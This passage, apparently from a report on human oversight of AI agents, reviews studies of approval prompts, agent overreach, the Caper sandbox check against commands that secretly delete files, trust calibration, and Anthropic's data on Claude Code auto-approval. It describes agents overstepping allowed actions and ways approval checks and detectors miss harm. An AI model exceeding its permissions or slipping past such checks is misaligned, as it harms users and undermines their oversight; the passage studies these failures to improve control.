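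Asking people fewer questions isn't enough by itself to stop overreach. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, the 35 people in Yan's second group chose whether the agent should always go ahead, always ask or never do it. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the overreach. People chose "ask" for most of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The group that reviewed everything approved 40%.

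Some of that higher approval rate is expected, because people who chose "never" for private data no longer saw requests they would have refused. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

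Better approval prompts have to show the user what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line.

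Approving a whole plan takes fewer questions than approving each action, and it lets the user see how the steps fit together. Seeing the steps together matters because an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, she might let an agent copy customer records into a report and later let it send the report to an outside address, having forgotten what is in it. But a plan can't show her a command that the agent hasn't chosen yet, so approving the plan can't replace every later check.

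A different check could show what a command does before its effects become permanent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one called Caper, described in *Shall We Approve?*. Their example is "make clean", a command that normally deletes files a program can rebuild. What it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so it might remove only those files in one project and all the source code in another. A person or classifier given only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

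Caper runs the command in an isolated copy of the working environment without network access. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to connect to anything. A separate language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

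Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. When they replaced the tool with a harmless one, Caper blocked the command in only 1% of the tasks. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto mode, but it used another company's model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's own version.

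Caper can't undo effects outside the computer, such as a sent e-mail, so it runs commands without a network. It also gives its report to a model instead of a person. A user might find "this will delete your source code and its history" much easier to judge than "make clean", but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people who saw the report would catch more mistakes.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The cost rule supports this even if the user is a fairly poor reviewer, because each mistake can do so much harm. But she will review better if an automated check handles the routine commands and the agent asks her about things she knows but the check can't determine, such as whether job 4812 is hers.

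## How experience and control change users' trust

Maes and Kozierok thought users would come to trust a calendar agent gradually, by watching it learn from them. If this works, their trust rises for the tasks the agent does well and falls for those it does badly.

However, her experience can go out of date. An agent that had a dozen memories in the first week may have two hundred by the third month, so her early opinion of it may be too low. With a coding agent, the maker may replace the underlying model overnight. Her months of experience are then partly with a different program, and she may not know it has changed.

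A user may also be slow to notice differences in agents' quality. Lee and See use the term *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user with poor resolution might trust an agent about equally whether it is right 70% or 95% of the time. More experience won't help her much unless she keeps count of how often the agent is right.

### Faults in a simulated plant

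The classic experiments on how trust changes used industrial automation. Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. The operators could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and asked the operators to rate their trust.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, report that these ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Otherwise, with a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. This fits poorly with Maes's expectation that trust grows over time, but the plant's controllers didn't learn, so the operators had less reason to become more trusting.

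When operators lost trust in one function of a component, they also trusted its other function less, but their trust in the plant's other components didn't fall. Similarly, if a calendar agent wrongly declines an invitation, its user may stop letting it accept invitations as well, but keep using her e-mail agent. Distrusting both calendar functions is partly reasonable, because the agent uses the same memories to predict both replies.

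Lee and Moray studied how operators' trust changed from one trial to the next. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Trust runs from 0 to 10. Each trial scores 10 if nothing went wrong and 0 if there was a fault, and the new trust level is 0.7 times the old level plus 0.3 times that score. If an operator's trust starts at 10, one fault lowers it to 7, and four trials without a fault bring it back to about 9.3. If the fault continues instead, her trust falls to 4.9, then 3.4, then 2.4.

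Trust that changes gradually lags behind a system's actual reliability. Operators trust a controller too little for a while after a repair and too much for a while after a new fault. The lag is useful when a single mistake is weak evidence about the next trial, as with a calendar agent that is right nine times in ten. It is less useful when a coding agent has just deleted a database, because one mistake like that may be reason enough to take the task away from it.

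Whether people use automation depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the automation. In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model based on operators' trust in the controllers, their confidence in running the plant by hand, and their general leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. The third experiment confirmed the model with different faults. It also linked the operators' leanings to their general attitudes to automation, so part of the variation the model explained reflects lasting differences between people.

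Self-confidence helps explain why two people who trust an agent equally may use it differently. An office manager who can't program may let a coding agent write a whole script, while a programmer who trusts the agent just as much writes the difficult part herself.

But self-confidence can be mistaken too. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what operators did before severe accidents. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when a disturbance made the plant hard to control by hand. The rest stayed with manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Likewise, a calendar user who double-books herself every week might blame a busy month rather than her own scheduling, and never consider that the agent would do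 better.

Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise looked more often at automation they didn't trust. It makes sense to check something reliable less often, but a person who has stopped checking sees little that could change her mind, so her trust may stay high long after the agent has got worse.

Muir and Moray reported that trust grows first from faith, then from dependability and finally from predictability. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of trust. This disagreement concerns which beliefs trust grows from, so it doesn't directly challenge the finding that faults lower trust.

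The plant also gave operators quick feedback, because a faulty pump soon spoiled the output. By contrast, a programmer may accept a change from a coding agent and not discover the bug for months. By then she has had a long period of apparently good experience with the agent, and may not connect the bug with it.

### Claude Code users over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code as they gained experience. At that time, the program asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

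Users could also interrupt Claude during a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls this a slight increase, which is fair in absolute terms, although the rate nearly doubled.

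Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It attributes the interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop Claude halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Maes and Kozierok expected something similar, but these users gave Claude freedom for the whole session rather than for one type of action at a time.

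The same figures could arise without anyone's trust changing. For example, a group of 100 new users might include 20 who always use auto-approval and 80 who never do. If all 20 keep using Claude Code but only 30 of the others do, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%. The people with 750 sessions were certainly unusual. Anthropic counted only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so to reach 750 sessions by the time it published the study, they must have averaged about five a day.

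The default settings could also explain part of the rise. A new user has to discover auto-approval before she can turn it on, so someone who would have chosen it on her first day may only find it after a month, and her sessions will then look like growing trust. Anthropic acknowledges that users may simply be adjusting the product to their preferences.

Habit is another possibility. People approve nearly all the prompts they see, and some may turn the prompts off because they are tired of clicking. Average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week, according to a later Anthropic report, so habits have plenty of time to form.

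The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret, because it may come entirely from the change in mode. If users interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when using auto-approval, then raising the share of auto-approval sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, assuming sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. Experienced users could then be as watchful as new ones in either mode, and interrupt more only because they use auto-approval more often, which gives them no prompt at which to refuse an action.

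Interruptions don't always mean that the user has caught a mistake, either. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them:

- In 32%, the user was giving Claude missing technical information or correcting it.
- In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.
- In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.
- In another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step herself, such as testing the program.
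- In 5%, she had changed her mind about what she wanted.

Only the first two groups clearly include cases where something had gone wrong, and a user can notice that Claude is slow without reading its work. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. So the higher rate shows that many of these users were still paying attention, but not how many mistakes they missed. There is some reason to worry about missed mistakes, because operators in the plant experiments who trusted the automation looked at it less.

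Anthropic offers the length of Claude's longest turns as further evidence of growing trust. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, and Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced jumps with each new release. But improvements to the product could also produce a smooth increase. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic attributes partly to a rapid influx of users. If new users can shorten the longest turns, earlier changes in who was using the program could also have lengthened them.

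Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent improved or because they gained experience with it, and the figures can't separate the two. These figures are also per session, whereas the rise from 5% to 9% is per turn.

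People sometimes give agents more freedom without having more reason to trust them. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Nobody is likely to approve thousands of steps one at a time, so people rely on the agent for lack of a practical alternative, like the calendar user who has too many invitations to answer herself.

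The figures are good evidence that experienced users supervise Claude Code differently, approving less beforehand and intervening more afterwards. They are weaker evidence that these users trust it more, because Anthropic measured behavior rather than beliefs. To test whether trust increases, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time, ask them what they expect of Claude, and compare interruptions within each mode.

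Auto-approval will be an even poorer sign of trust in future, as more users get it by default. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, and in October it announced the same change for new sessions in most Claude apps on several subscription plans. A new user with this default starts without a prompt for each action, before she has had any chance to learn whether she can trust the agent.

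### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents excerpts from two public debates in 1997, which were mainly about whether users are in control of an agent. Shneiderman wanted programs that let users see what is happening, predict what each action will do and reverse it. He also asked for more automation, provided it preserved the user's "responsibility, responsibility, responsibility".

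Shneiderman's argument is strongest where it connects prediction with responsibility. A user who drags a file into a folder knows what will happen, so she can answer for the result. If a program chooses the action for her, she may not be able to foresee the result, and people start to speak as if the computer were responsible. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages this. He said that when computers fail, the cause is either the programmers or the operators.

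Predictability also matters in an emergency. Shneiderman said that people in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch automation off when they are unsure what it will do. They may then lose its help when they need it.

He also thought that delegation can keep people from noticing things. One of his displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days each had waited for a treatment plan. Users saw unexpected lines of dots, which looked like a bug. The dots turned out to be people arrested in the same county on the same day, all for possessing narcotics. A designer who built an agent to report cases over the official limit of 25 days probably would not have thought to look for this.

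Maes replied that people can't do everything themselves, however good the display is. Computers had once held only what their owners put there, but now they were connected to a Web that changed constantly and had no overall structure. She added that some tasks aren't worth doing oneself, even with a perfect interface. If her car had one, she would still rather let a mechanic repair it and control the details, as long as the job got done more or less satisfactorily.

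Maes thought users could delegate a task and still keep some control over it. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace where agents buy and sell second-hand goods for people. A student could tell her agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until near the end of two months. She couldn't predict who would buy the CD or at what price, but she knew it wouldn't sell for less than $9. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that users must still be able to do the task themselves.

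By the end, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the titles of their talks suggest. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" if the interface stays predictable, like an engine that adjusts itself while the accelerator works as usual. Maes said agents complement direct manipulation, and that users have to understand what an agent does and what its limits are.

Shneiderman and Maes still differed on whether a person can answer for an action she didn't predict. Kasbah supports Maes, because a seller who sets a floor of $9 has agreed to every higher price and can reasonably accept responsibility for a sale at $9.50. But the do-it threshold gives the user no such limit, because it doesn't specify what the agent may do. Shneiderman's objection is therefore stronger against confidence thresholds than against delegation within limits that the user can state and understand.

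A limit also helps only if the user knows how the agent behaves. During the second debate, Maes called Shneiderman's autofocus camera a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph them at the time, and nearly all his pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among himself for not explaining this, Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning.

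Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, studied test users of CALO, a large office assistant that learned from its users. They identified eight themes that affected trust and concluded that explanations from the agent could address most of the users' concerns. This fits Maes's idea of showing the past cases behind a prediction. But the study asked users about their concerns, so it can't establish whether explanations would lead them to trust CALO only when it was right.

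### Real and apparent control

Norman (1994), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, argued that people's comfort with technology depends on feeling in control of it. He wanted agents to reassure users that everything was going to plan. In 1995, Maes went further and said that users should at least have the impression of control. In the debate, she said that users must be able to take control when they want it and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman also claimed that his displays give people the feeling of control, and that this lets them be responsible for their decisions.

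A user has real control over an agent if her choices change what it does in the way she intends. If she only believes they do, her control is apparent. A "stop" button that takes effect after the agent has finished deleting her files gives her only apparent control. Such a button may reassure her, which is helpful when the agent is working as planned but harmful when it isn't. A folder that keeps deleted files for a month gives her real control even if she doesn't know about it, though she can't use it until she does.

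A little control can make people much more willing to rely on a program. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm that usually did better. People chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

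The people in that experiment also made better forecasts as a result, because the algorithm was more accurate than they were. If it had been less accurate, the same freedom to make small adjustments might have led them to rely on it when they should have rejected it. A designer can therefore easily increase reliance on an agent by allowing small adjustments, even if the agent is not accurate enough to justify it.

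*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how control affects trust in an agent that sends messages. The 450 participants first supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in a group chat to know. An agent then took part in the chat on their behalf. The chat was either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of travel plans with two relatives, and programs played the colleagues and relatives.

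The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three levels of autonomy:

- **No autonomy.** The agent wrote each message, and the participant had to approve or edit it.
- **Risk-contingent autonomy.** The agent sent messages by itself but asked for approval when a separate model detected information that might be sensitive.
- **Full autonomy.** The agent sent everything, and the participant could only watch.

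They also varied what the agent knew. Some agents had all the participant's information, some had only what she was willing to share, and some had none. This made nine groups of 50 people.

People with the risk-contingent agent reported 0.49 points more trust on the survey's scale, and 0.79 points less concern about privacy, than people who approved every message. The benefit was clearest when the agent had access to everything. People with fully autonomous agents didn't differ significantly from those who approved each message.

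People with the risk-contingent agent also felt more in control, by 0.48 points, even though they controlled fewer messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift the burden onto them, whereas a question about a real risk helps them act on it. From their analysis, they attribute the gain in trust to this feeling of control. But the same survey measured both, so trusting the agent more may instead have made people feel more in control.

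Participants' actual control didn't clearly improve. Among those whose agent had all their information, 34 of 50 people (68%) in the risk-contingent autonomy group recognised that the agent had revealed something sensitive, compared with 31 of 50 (62%) with no autonomy and 29 of 50 (58%) with full autonomy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The risk-contingent agent also asked only when the detector flagged a problem. Across the experiment, the detector raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 messages that contained sensitive information, about one in six of all such messages. Under risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sends a missed message without asking, and the user may feel in control because nothing seems wrong. But people who experienced a missed warning generally reported less trust, which suggests that at least some of them noticed.

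Each participant had a single session of about 15 minutes, in a simulated chat where a leak had no consequences. The results can't show whether people would still trust the agent after it leaked information to a real colleague, or whether they would still read its questions after a month. But they suggest that asking at the right moments can leave people feeling more in control than asking all the time, which is what Maes and Kozierok hoped to achieve with their two thresholds. This agent, however, asked when a message looked risky rather than when its confidence was low.

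### Thresholds, interruptions, undoing and reports

Users can control an agent before, during or after an action, and each kind of control fails in different circumstances.

| Kind of control | When the user exercises it | What she can do with it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a threshold | Before the agent acts | Decide how sure the agent must be for each type of action | The score is misleading, or she can't tell which actions will pass |
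| Interrupting | While the agent is working | Stop harm that takes time to build up | She isn't watching, or the action is too fast |
| Undoing | After the action | Restore the earlier state | The effect has reached other people, or no copy remains |
| Reading reports | After the action | Find mistakes and change the settings | She doesn't read them, or they omit what matters |

A confidence threshold takes the least effort because users set it once and it applies to every later action. But it can stay in effect after they have forgotten about it. Reports can remind users of the threshold by showing which actions passed it and how those actions turned out. Without such reports, users have little basis for raising or lowering it.

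Being able to interrupt an agent gives a user control over things she didn't foresee, but only if she is paying attention. If she checks the screen every five minutes during a 45-minute task and the agent goes wrong at a random moment, it will continue for two and a half minutes on average before she looks, and then she has to recognise the problem. That is soon enough to stop the agent from rewriting the wrong part of a program, but too late to stop a payment.

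Users of an autonomous agent need to know how to take over from it. Bainbridge (1983) observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Automation handles the routine cases and leaves the person with the unusual ones. A programmer who has delegated all her ordinary work for a year may struggle to step in when the agent fails at something hard.

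Undoing an action requires less attention than approving it beforehand, because a user can wait until she sees the result. If she can restore any file, she can also let a new agent work for a week and see what it does, which wouldn't be safe if its mistakes were permanent. Anthropic had Claude estimate what proportion of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and the estimate was only 0.8%. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would still take about eight that nobody could undo, and those are the actions she most needs to control in advance.

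The controls work best together. A calendar user might let the agent file messages freely because she can move them back, set a high do-it threshold for acceptances, handle refusals herself, and read the report on Fridays. As she learns how the agent behaves, she can change one of these arrangements without changing the rest. A single switch for full auto-approval doesn't let her do that, which is one reason turning it on is such weak evidence of what she trusts the agent to do.

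The gradual method also requires that the agent's mistakes do little harm while the user is learning. In the debate, someone asked Maes about medical systems and cockpits, where mistakes are dangerous. She answered that she had been working on a different kind of problem, in which an agent might suggest the wrong Web page and do no great harm. She chose such problems because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. A user can learn from a few bad suggestions how far to trust an agent that recommends Web pages, but can't safely learn this way with an agent that has the only copy of a customer database.
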